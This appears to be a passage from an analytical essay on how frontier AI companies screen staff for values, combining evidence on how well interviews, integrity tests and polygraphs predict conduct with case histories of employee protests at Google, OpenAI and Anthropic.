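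In February 2020, the journalist Karen Hao published an account in MIT Technology Review of three days she had spent at OpenAI's office. According to The Next Web, she found that the company tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its charter. This value commitment continues after hiring, and its effect depends on what managers measure. Managers who gave bonuses for enthusiasm, rather than for useful conduct such as delaying an unsafe release, would teach people to quote the charter. The pay policy had evidently not closed a gap that Hao also found between what the company professed in public and how it operated in private, which the same outlet described in *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

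Any such standard is harder to keep when a company grows quickly. When Avila joined OpenAI, it aimed to grow to 300 people, and by September 2025 it had more than 3,000. Exponent estimates that it had about 4,500 in early 2026, and cites a Financial Times report that it plans to have nearly 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI meets that target, more than two in five of its employees will have joined within the year, and many of them will soon be judging whether new applicants share the mission.

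### Scale AI's promise to hire on merit

In 2024 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, announced that hiring on merit would be a permanent policy, which he called "MEI: merit, excellence, and intelligence". Scale would search widely for talent and choose the best person for each job. Wang attributed all of the company's success to this approach. He argued that it would naturally produce a variety of backgrounds and ideas, because excellence is not confined to any one group.

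His policy has an advantage over Anthropic's. An interviewer can watch someone solve a programming problem, but has to guess at her motives. A candidate who dislikes talking about her feelings, or who has never read an essay about AI risk, would have a fairer chance at a company that judged her only on her work.

But Wang did not promise to consider only that. Most of his statement concerns demographic criteria, and he ruled out choosing people because of their race or gender. He also wrote that "orthodoxy or virtue signaling" had never swayed the company's decisions. A doctrine about the dangers of AI could count as an orthodoxy, and the policy would then also rule out choosing people for their value commitments. But Wang gave no example, and the rest of the statement suggests that he mainly had diversity policies in mind. He also described hiring as inviting someone "to join our mission".

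The statement leaves even more room for character vetting. Wang wanted people to be judged by "the content of their character", and colleagues also by their talent, skills and work ethic. This is hard to reconcile with his closing assurance that Scale chooses everyone only for outstanding talent. On the most natural reading, the policy rejects demographic criteria, may reject tests of belief, and permits judgements of character.

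A company's business can also select for values without any interview. Wang listed work for the US Department of Defense among Scale's successes. Engineers who object to military work would probably not apply, so Scale could end up with staff who broadly agree about it.

The work could also do harm, so character could matter. Since the time of GPT-2, an early language model, Scale had helped OpenAI with a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. The people who run this work have some influence over what a model learns to do, like the teachers of young AIs whom Bill Hibbard wanted to screen. A customer can have a second person check a sample of the judgements, which would catch much careless work, but a few deliberately misleading ones among many thousands would be harder to find.

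### How the conditions compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Scale AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants besides skill | Interest in the mission, and values that hold under pressure | Alignment with the mission, and concern about safety | Good character and a strong work ethic |
| When it finds out | Recruiter's call, culture interview and references | Mainly the early calls, perhaps also later interviews and references | No stage specified |
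| Who judges | A nominated employee conducts the culture interview; the hiring manager reportedly settles disputes | Recruiters, hiring managers and interviewers | Wang interviewed each hire or approved the file |
| What happens to people who disagree | Coaches report that thoughtful critics can pass but people who cannot explain the case for safety tend to fail | No stated rule; recruiters want people who believe in the mission | No stated rule; the policy rejects "orthodoxy" |

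If the coaching firm is right that the hiring manager settles disputes at Anthropic, then the manager, who needs someone to do the work, can overrule a culture interviewer's objection to an engineer's values. This would protect candidates from an interviewer who mistakes shyness for insincerity. It would also make the values condition weakest when the company most wants the applicant's skills, as it will with anyone who could make its models much more capable.

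Unlike Debian, none of these companies has a stated rule that refusing to agree with its principles ends an application. Debian also keeps a log of each examination, while Anthropic gives rejected applicants no explanation. A rejected critic therefore can't tell from the reply whether Anthropic's interviewers welcome informed critics or quietly turn them all away.

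## How well can a test tell who is safe, and what do its mistakes cost?

When an interviewer at Anthropic turns down an applicant over her values, he is predicting how she would have behaved, and nobody will ever find out whether he was right. Other employers make similar predictions about shop assistants, engineers and soldiers. Psychologists have compared many of those predictions with what people went on to do, so there is evidence about how much employers can learn from a test or an interview.

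### Predicting ordinary performance

Most of this research measures a test's accuracy by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. The coefficient runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for. A coefficient of 0.4, which is good for a single test, means the scores account for 16% of the variation.

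To see what this means in practice, suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, she will turn out to be the better worker with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the coefficient and the angle is in radians. Tossing a coin would get this right half the time. A test with r = 0.4 gets it right 63% of the time.

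Psychologists long relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave several methods coefficients above 0.5. Those figures included a large upward adjustment because employers see only the performance of the people they hire. If they hire people for their scores, those scores will be similar, which makes the test look weaker than it is. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that analysts had applied this adjustment to many studies that did not need it. They explain in a later paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire these people, so their scores varied nearly as much as those of applicants.

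| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better of two applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31, later 0.23 | 60%, later 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. The figure for these interviews comes from about 100 studies of more than 7,000 people. The first revised figure for mental ability comes from nearly 900 studies of almost 89,000 people, and the lower one comes from 113 studies from this century. Anthropic reportedly suggests questions for its culture interview but doesn't fully script them, so that interview is probably between structured and unstructured.

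Results vary widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the coefficient for structured interviews lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. For unstructured interviews, the bottom of that range is about zero, so some employers learn nothing from them. Character vetting often depends on references and trial periods, for which there is less evidence. In the 1998 summary, the coefficients were 0.26 for reference checks and 0.44 for job tryouts, but Sackett and colleagues left both out of their revision for lack of information.

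Employers can do better by combining methods. Combining six, including interviews, biographical questions and an integrity test, gives a coefficient of 0.61 on the revised figures. The researchers Oh, Le and Roth have objected that the revision sometimes removes justified adjustments, but the largest adjustment that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible would raise the coefficient for structured interviews only to 0.48.

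The methods that best predict job performance tend to be those most like the job. An AI project would therefore probably learn more by asking an applicant to find the fault in a safety argument than by giving her a general personality questionnaire. But a supervisor's rating mostly reflects how well someone does her job, and a project also wants to know whether she would steal from it or hide a mistake.

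### A dispute about honesty tests

Integrity tests come closer to addressing that question. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report for the US Congress, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used them, mainly when hiring for jobs such as shop assistant. Some tests are overt, with questions such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others have a disguised purpose, with questions such as "how often do you blush?"

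The most favourable evidence comes from *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993), which pooled 665 coefficients covering 576,460 data points. It estimated that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings with a coefficient of 0.41. That estimate used only the 23 studies, covering 7,550 people, that had tested applicants and followed them after hiring. The tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone.

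Nearly twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 studies that met stricter standards and found a coefficient of only 0.15 for job performance. The coefficient was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

They found a higher coefficient, 0.32, for what psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, such as theft or unjustified absence. But it depended heavily on how the behaviour was measured. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, and 0.15 when the employer's records were used. People who admit to dubious attitudes on a test may also be more willing to admit to misconduct in a survey, in which case the higher figure partly measures frankness. A thief who lies on both also makes the test look better than it is, because his good score matches the clean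 record he reports.

Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their inclusion criteria.

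Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to work out which analysis was right. They concluded that neither the excluded studies nor the statistical adjustments were likely to explain the difference, and they could not find the cause because neither team had published all the figures it used. When Sackett and colleagues needed one number for integrity tests, they averaged 0.44 (the older analysis's figure after their own adjustment) and 0.18 (the newer one's) to get 0.31. Neither analysis supports that number, so it's best to think of integrity tests as somewhere between useful and nearly useless.

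Coefficients are also little help in estimating how many honest people a test would exclude, but one study in the Office of Technology Assessment's report is more informative. An employer gave an integrity test to 3,790 people, hired them all whatever their scores, and later caught 91 of them stealing. Of those 91, 75 (82%) had failed the test, but so had 2,145 (58%) of the 3,699 people the employer never caught. Workers who failed were about three times as likely to be caught as those who passed (3.4% against 1.0%), yet nearly 97% of those who failed were never caught.

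Some of them surely stole without being caught, so the true rate of false alarms is somewhat lower. The test's publisher conducted this study and the other four of its kind in the report. In *Integrity Testing*, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) complained that the report might mislead businesses and legislators about the tests' proper role. All three later helped write the test publishers' response to Van Iddekinge and colleagues.

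The report also raised the problem that a consistent test makes the same mistake about the same person every time, which would matter more in a small field like AI. An honest applicant whom one interviewer misjudges can hope for a better interviewer at the next company, but if every company uses the same questionnaire, she may fail it everywhere.

### Faking and coaching

Applicants can often guess which answer an employer wants. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with other people. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, which puts the average applicant above about two-thirds of the non-applicants. The applicants may have been more conscientious to begin with. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids this problem by reviewing 20 studies that tested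 the same people twice, and it found that they gave moderately more flattering answers when a job depended on the test.

Exaggerated answers do harm mainly when some applicants exaggerate more than others, because that changes the ranking. An applicant who plans to sell a company's secrets has more reason than anyone to give the answers the company wants.

Coaching can make the problem worse. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* describes an experiment in which people took both an overt test and a disguised one after receiving one of five sets of instructions. Some were told only to try to look good. Others learned simple rules for answering and how to avoid setting off the checks meant to expose faking. The rules raised scores on the overt test far more than the instruction to look good did. Neither coaching nor faking seemed to raise scores on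 the disguised test.

Among the participants who were trying to beat the tests, the more intelligent tended to get higher integrity scores. A frontier company that asks very intelligent people direct questions about their honesty may therefore be measuring their intelligence again, particularly when they can pay for coaching.

Questionnaires can reduce faking by making people choose between several statements that sound equally good, so that no answer is obviously correct. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found that scores on such questionnaires rise by only 0.06 standard deviations when the stakes are high. This format removes most of the exaggeration, but that doesn't show that the scores can identify a saboteur.

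### Why studies of ordinary misconduct miss rare disasters

The misconduct in these studies is mostly absence, lateness and petty theft. For an AI project, the greater concern is that someone will steal a model's weights, sabotage its training or conceal a dangerous fault. Results about shop staff may not carry over to these acts, for several reasons.

Researchers have too few cases to study. If one employee in 10,000 would eventually steal a model, a study of about 7,000 people, the size of the main integrity analyses, has an even chance of including no thieves. To observe 100 thieves, researchers would have to follow about a million employees, far more than the AI industry could supply.

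Detection is also unreliable. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the people who do best on a test could be the thieves who are best at avoiding capture. A study would then count them as honest employees and their test results as correct, and this error would grow as thieves got better at avoiding capture.

Finally, serious offenders can be excellent employees. A test that perfectly predicted supervisors' ratings would have given a high score to Jia Tan, who put the backdoor into xz. Spies have a reason to be punctual, helpful and modest, because good conduct gets them more access.

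Honest mistakes are common enough to study, and carelessness shows up in ordinary work. A project that is mainly worried about such mistakes can therefore learn something from a test of ability or understanding, or from a careful look at an applicant's past work. There is much weaker evidence that an interview can identify a future saboteur.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The US government has long tried to solve the harder problem with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using it on staff at the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. The review found 57 studies good enough to measure accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which the examinee knew exactly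 what he was lying about. In those conditions, the polygraph did much better than chance. Screening is harder, because a question such as "Have you ever revealed classified information?" may have no clear answer.

To show what this means for screening, the committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test that had an accuracy index of 0.90. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect test, and the committee thought 0.90 was better than anyone could expect of a real polygraph. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result has to be before they fail someone.

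| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most of the spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Spare most loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, investigators would have to examine about 200 loyal employees for each spy. The second setting misses eight of the ten spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly. An examiner who skipped the test and declared everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time.

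Doctors who screen for uncommon diseases face a similar problem, and they deal with it by giving a more accurate test to everyone who fails the first. The committee found that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph, and it advised agencies to treat a bad result only as a reason to investigate. It also worried about spies who had learned to control their responses, and about honest people whose nervousness would count against them.

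The committee thought polygraphs might still be useful as a deterrent. People who believe the machine works may confess, behave better or decide not to apply. Integrity tests may work this way too. In one study that the Office of Technology Assessment describes, a company's inventory losses fell most in the first two months after it began using an integrity test. Most of the staff had not changed, so better selection could hardly explain the drop. Perhaps employees had noticed that management was paying attention to theft.

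The opposite danger is that managers also come to believe in the test. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions, and that false alarms could deprive them of competent and highly skilled people. An AI company that thought its culture interview had filtered out untrustworthy people might likewise relax its access controls.

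### Ten thousand applicants to an AI project

To see how this arithmetic works in hiring, suppose 10,000 people apply to work on AI and 1% of them would do serious harm. A test rejects 80% of the harmful applicants and 20% of the others, whom I'll call sound.

| | Harmful | Sound | Total | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Refused | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 | 3.9% |
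| Admitted | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 | 0.25% |

This assumption is generous. The real integrity test described above also screened out about 80% of known thieves, but it screened out 58% of everyone else too.

The test refuses 2,060 people, and 1,980 of them (96%) are sound. It is doing something useful all the same, because it cuts the harmful share of those admitted by three-quarters. Whether that makes the project safe depends on how many people it hires. If each member has a chance q of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that a team of n people contains at least one harmful member is

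1 − (1 − q)^n.

Here 1 − q is the chance that one member is sound, and (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that all n members are.

| Team size | Without the test (q = 1%) | With the test (q = 0.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 12% |
| 300 | 95% | 53% |

The test reduces the risk of having a harmful member from worrying to modest for a team of ten, and from near-certainty to roughly 50% for a team of 300. To bring the larger team's risk down to 5%, the test would have to stop almost 99 of the 100 harmful applicants while refusing only a fifth of the sound ones, and the research contains no evidence that such a test exists. If one harmful member is enough to ruin everything, this is a good argument for the Singularity Institute's preference for a tiny team.

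If the damage instead grows with the number of harmful people, the test is just as useful to the large team. It reduces the expected number of harmful members among 300 from 3 to about 0.76. That may be enough for a company worried about leaks of minor secrets, but one worried about a single theft of its best model has to rely on measures that still work when somebody on the staff is dishonest.

How a second test would change these figures depends on how the project uses it. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If applicants have to pass both tests, four harmful people get through, but the project refuses 3,564 sound ones. If the project gives the second test only to people who failed the first, as a doctor would, and refuses those who fail again, it refuses 396 sound people but admits 36 harmful ones. Assuming independence is optimistic, because someone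 who has learned to deceive one interviewer can probably deceive another. The National Research Council thought combining tests ought to help, but found no serious study of it for security screening.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that 1% of applicants are harmful, but nobody knows the true share. If it were one in 10,000, the same test would screen out about 2,500 sound people for every harmful one.

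### How many people have six rare qualities?

A project can also make itself safer by requiring more of the people it takes on, as the Singularity Institute did in 2012 with its six criteria. Criteria that may each sound reasonable shrink the pool very quickly when combined. If one person in ten has each of six independent traits, one in a million (0.1^6) has all six, or about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If only one person in a hundred has each trait, the expected number is 0.008, so there is probably no such person on Earth.

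Traits are rarely independent, though, and even slight correlations make a large difference to how many people would have all six. The next table shows that number if each trait follows a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between traits | Top tenth on all six | Top hundredth on all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | Fewer than one |
| 0.1 | About 220,000 | About 13 |
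| 0.3 | About 6 million | About 11,000 |
| 1 | 800 million | 80 million |

The pool grows so much because, when the traits are correlated, someone who is outstanding in five of them is more likely than a randomly chosen person to be outstanding in the sixth. With a correlation of 1, anyone who meets one criterion meets all six.

The true figure for a list like the institute's is probably towards the lower end. Sackett and colleagues cite average correlations of around 0.1 between mental ability and personality. Among five common hiring measures, including ability, conscientiousness and integrity, the highest correlation between any two was 0.37. Some traits may be negatively correlated. If Wei Dai was right that very rational people are less likely to be firmly committed to a cause, requiring both rationality and commitment would leave fewer people than the top row shows.

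Most of the people in these pools are also unavailable, because they are children, have never studied mathematics, or like their current jobs. The project still has to identify the rest. If it uses six tests, each of which correctly passes 80% of the people who have the trait it measures, and the mistakes are independent, 0.8^6, or 26%, of fully qualified applicants will pass them all. A project should therefore consider how much harm a new criterion would prevent before adding it, since even a well-chosen one excludes some good applicants.

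### When should a project refuse someone?

By the earlier formula for admitting an applicant, a project should refuse her if

p > V / (V + H),

where p is the probability that she would do harm, H the size of that harm, and V the value of her work if she does none (previously written as B).

If the harm would be ten times the value of her work, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. If it would be a thousand times that value, the limit is about 0.1%.

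The rule also shows when a test is worth giving. In the invented example, an applicant who fails has a 3.9% chance of being harmful and one who passes has a 0.25% chance. With H = 10V, both chances are below the limit of 9%, so the project should admit even people who fail, and giving the test wastes time. With H = 1,000V, both are above the limit of 0.1%, so it should refuse even people who pass. The result changes the decision only when H is between about 25 and 396 times V. A stricter or more lenient pass mark would move that range, but if the harm is large enough, it would still be unsafe to fill the post with someone who passed a test this accurate.

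Reducing H is often easier than improving the test. Suppose a new engineer could do harm worth 1,000V with access to the model's weights, but only 10V without it. Denying her that access raises the acceptable risk about ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9%, while the test only reduces her risk to a quarter of what it was. The project could then hire her for the less sensitive job without giving her the test.

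A refused applicant may still do harm somewhere else, which the calculation so far leaves out. If the project aims to reduce harm overall and not only to protect its own record, it should replace H, the harm she would do inside, with the net harm of admitting her. This is H − sE, where s is the chance that she gets a job at another project and E is the harm she would do there.

Suppose H = 1,000V and a rival's models are just as dangerous, so that E = 1,000V too. If she is certain to get the other job, the net harm is zero, the limit rises to 100%, and the project has no reason to refuse her. If the rival is more careless, the net harm is negative, and the careful project would make the world safer by hiring her and watching her closely.

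However, this argument holds only if she is nearly certain to find equally dangerous work elsewhere. If she has an even chance of finding it, the net harm is still 500V and the limit rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. If her chance is 90%, the limit rises to 1%. The careful project may also have secrets that the rival lacks, which would make her more dangerous there than at the rival.

The same adjustment applies to V. If she is sound, she will do good work for the rival too, so the world loses only part of V when the careful project refuses her. Suppose she would do 90% as much good elsewhere if she is sound, and 90% as much harm if she isn't. V and H then both shrink to a tenth, so their ratio and the limit stay the same. The case for refusal disappears only if refusing her would move the harm elsewhere but lose the good work. That could happen if the rival had no use for her best skills, such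 as finding faults in a safety design, but would still give her the passwords.

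## Have staff chosen for their values changed what AI companies do?

One argument for hiring committed people is that they will object when a company drifts from its aims. Staff at AI companies have objected many times since 2018, in petitions, open letters and resignations, which provides some evidence of how much difference objecting makes.

A protest can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the protesters' principles. They may be defending the value of their shares, or the company may give in only because it can't replace them. Conviction and money help explain why people protest, while bargaining power helps explain whether it works. On a simple reckoning, a company will give in when

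n × d × R > C,

where n is the number of protesters, d the chance that each will leave if the company ignores them, R the cost of replacing one of them, and C the cost of doing what they ask. Suppose 1,000 people sign a petition, 1% of them would really leave, and replacing each would cost $2 million. Ignoring them would cost the company $20 million, so it would keep any contract worth more than that. Stronger convictions would raise d, but so would a good offer from a rival, even for people with no convictions at all.

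### Military contracts

In March 2018, news broke that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Employees petitioned Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against future military work. By mid-May, nearly 4,000 had signed and about a dozen had resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business said the company would not renew the contract. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) describes a celebratory email sent to the signers that afternoon.

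Conviction best explains this protest. Giving up a customer would not raise the value of employees' Google shares, and those who resigned left good jobs. Thousands of employees objected, but nothing suggests that Google had hired them for their views on war.

The victory did not last. Google publicly pledged afterwards not to develop AI for weapons, but removed the pledge in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the number later reached about 1,000. By early May, Google had not backed down and had told staff it was proud to work with the military.

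A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan why she thought staff had less influence in 2026. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, said many colleagues did not even know about the deal. In terms of the formula, n, d and R had all fallen.

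C had probably risen as well. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had accepted similar terms. Only Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The Pentagon punished it by telling contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelling the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's refusal is the best example of a company with value-tested staff giving up money for a principle, but it is much less clear that the staff were responsible. Executives negotiated with the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei had publicly set the two limits himself. Knowing that his employees would support him may have made it easier to refuse, but he might have done the same with a less committed workforce.

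The refusal also did not keep AI out of classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Engadget covered a letter in which more than 450 people, almost 400 of them at Google, urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands too. After OpenAI faced internal dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI's staff helped win these concessions, but the boycott makes it hard to tell how much they achieved on their own.

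### The weekend OpenAI's staff defeated its board

OpenAI's employees had far more power in November 2023. A non-profit's board governed the company, and its job was to put benefiting humanity before profit. On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

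The OpenAI employees who signed the letter threatening to quit risked less than their threat suggests, because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that other companies were trying to recruit them too. Some of the signers may not have meant it. Wccftech relays a Business Insider report in which a former employee said the threat was a bluff because most of the staff did not want to work for Microsoft. But the board could not be sure of that, and if the threat was real, the company would soon have lost most of its staff.

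Many signers also stood to gain from Altman's return. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (2023), Shontell called the sale "as good as dead" without him. She also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. In *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor found three former employees who had planned to sell but no longer expected the sale to happen, or at least not at that price.

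The signers themselves appealed to the mission, accusing the board of undermining it. According to the copy of their letter described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023), executives warned that the company might collapse, and the board replied that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. To the signers, this reply showed that the directors were unfit. Yet the mission was to make AI benefit humanity, and closing a company that has become a danger to humanity could serve that aim.

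Someone who put the mission first could still have had good reasons to sign. The board had barely explained its decision, and if everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same technology without a non-profit in charge. But the signers might also have been committed to OpenAI itself, to their colleagues, or to Altman.

The actions of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, show how these loyalties can conflict. He wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and voted to dismiss him, then signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He testified in court that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Money could also have mattered, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

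Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave a similar account of the other signers. In an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said employees had heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction. Some, she said, were about to make a lot of money, while others loved their team or cared about their work. She also said some had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him. Toner has an obvious interest in this version, and OpenAI's new chairman replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. But such a high figure would also be expected if people were afraid to be among the few who did not sign.

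At most 23 employees refused to sign because they put the mission first. If a third of the staff, about 257 people, cared more about the mission than about the company, at least 91% of them signed. OpenAI had by then spent years telling its staff to care about the mission, and had reportedly tied their pay to it. Either these efforts produced few people who would side with the board against the company, or the employees who put the mission first thought that saving the company was the best way to serve it.

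### People who left, and what it cost them

Over the next year, many of the people who worried most about safety left OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had joined because of its mission, worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI. At the end of 2024, the company told her it was dissolving the team. It offered the members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. She testified that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work, Piedmont Exedra reports. OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. In February 2026, it dismantled its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

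These people had sometimes changed what their companies did while they were there. According to one former employee, the first draft of OpenAI's safety framework left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be extremely dangerous. Several employees argued that OpenAI should promise not to release such a model unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company added that promise. Many of the people who had spoken up later left.

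Resignations can undo the effect of careful hiring. Suppose 100 employees are willing to object to unsafe decisions, and half of those remaining resign after each serious dispute. After three disputes only 12 or 13 are left, so the company's fourth unsafe decision meets much less resistance than its first. This is one reason for concerned staff to stay. In 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reported that many staff had shared their worries privately with researchers working on a government-commissioned study, because they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

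OpenAI's exit agreement gave departing staff another reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Vox revealed that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's apology, which said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents leaked afterwards contained such terms and had been signed by Altman and other executives.

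OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. Anyone who had refused to sign before then had shown conviction by risking a fortune. But the company's retreat is easier to explain by money and bargaining power than by their conviction. Every current employee who owned shares had a reason to want the terms gone, recruits would have asked about them, and OpenAI gave up very little by removing them.

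In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws "are insufficient", as quoted by The Verge Today, because these laws focus on illegal activity and most of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's 2025 act on frontier AI gave some protection to staff who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have helped, but it was one of many influences on that law.

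The clearest evidence of conviction comes from twelve former OpenAI employees who still had shares in the company. In April 2025, they asked a court to consider their objections to OpenAI's plan to restructure. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose a lot of money if the lawsuit succeeded. Later that year, after negotiating with two state attorneys general, OpenAI restructured but left the non-profit formally in control. Unlike the former employees, the attorneys general could have blocked the plan.

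### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. It was the largest protest about AI safety so far, but signing took little courage for most of them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed (Fortune, 2026), and both companies endorsed the text (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

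*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes an early copy of the list with 1,134 signatories, 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Anthropic's large share is what one would expect if the company favours people who worry about AI when hiring, but its employees could also have signed to please their chief executive, who had signed. Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests some of them still saw a risk in signing.

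They were also asking for a rule that would bind every company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company thought it could slow down alone. Such a rule would make C much smaller, because no company would lose its place to a rival. That helps explain why executives could support this protest when they had resisted others.

The following month, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its stated safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. It did not fit the idea that the company with the more carefully chosen staff would be more cautious, but the two companies were judging different models, and OpenAI's may have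 been more dangerous.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. In his view, neither company was behaving responsibly.

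If Coxon is right, Anthropic has hired people who share its concern, and that concern has become a reason to keep building. Two senior colleagues partly confirmed this, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither resigned. They may do more good by staying, particularly if their replacements would care less, but the same argument would apply however dangerous the work became.

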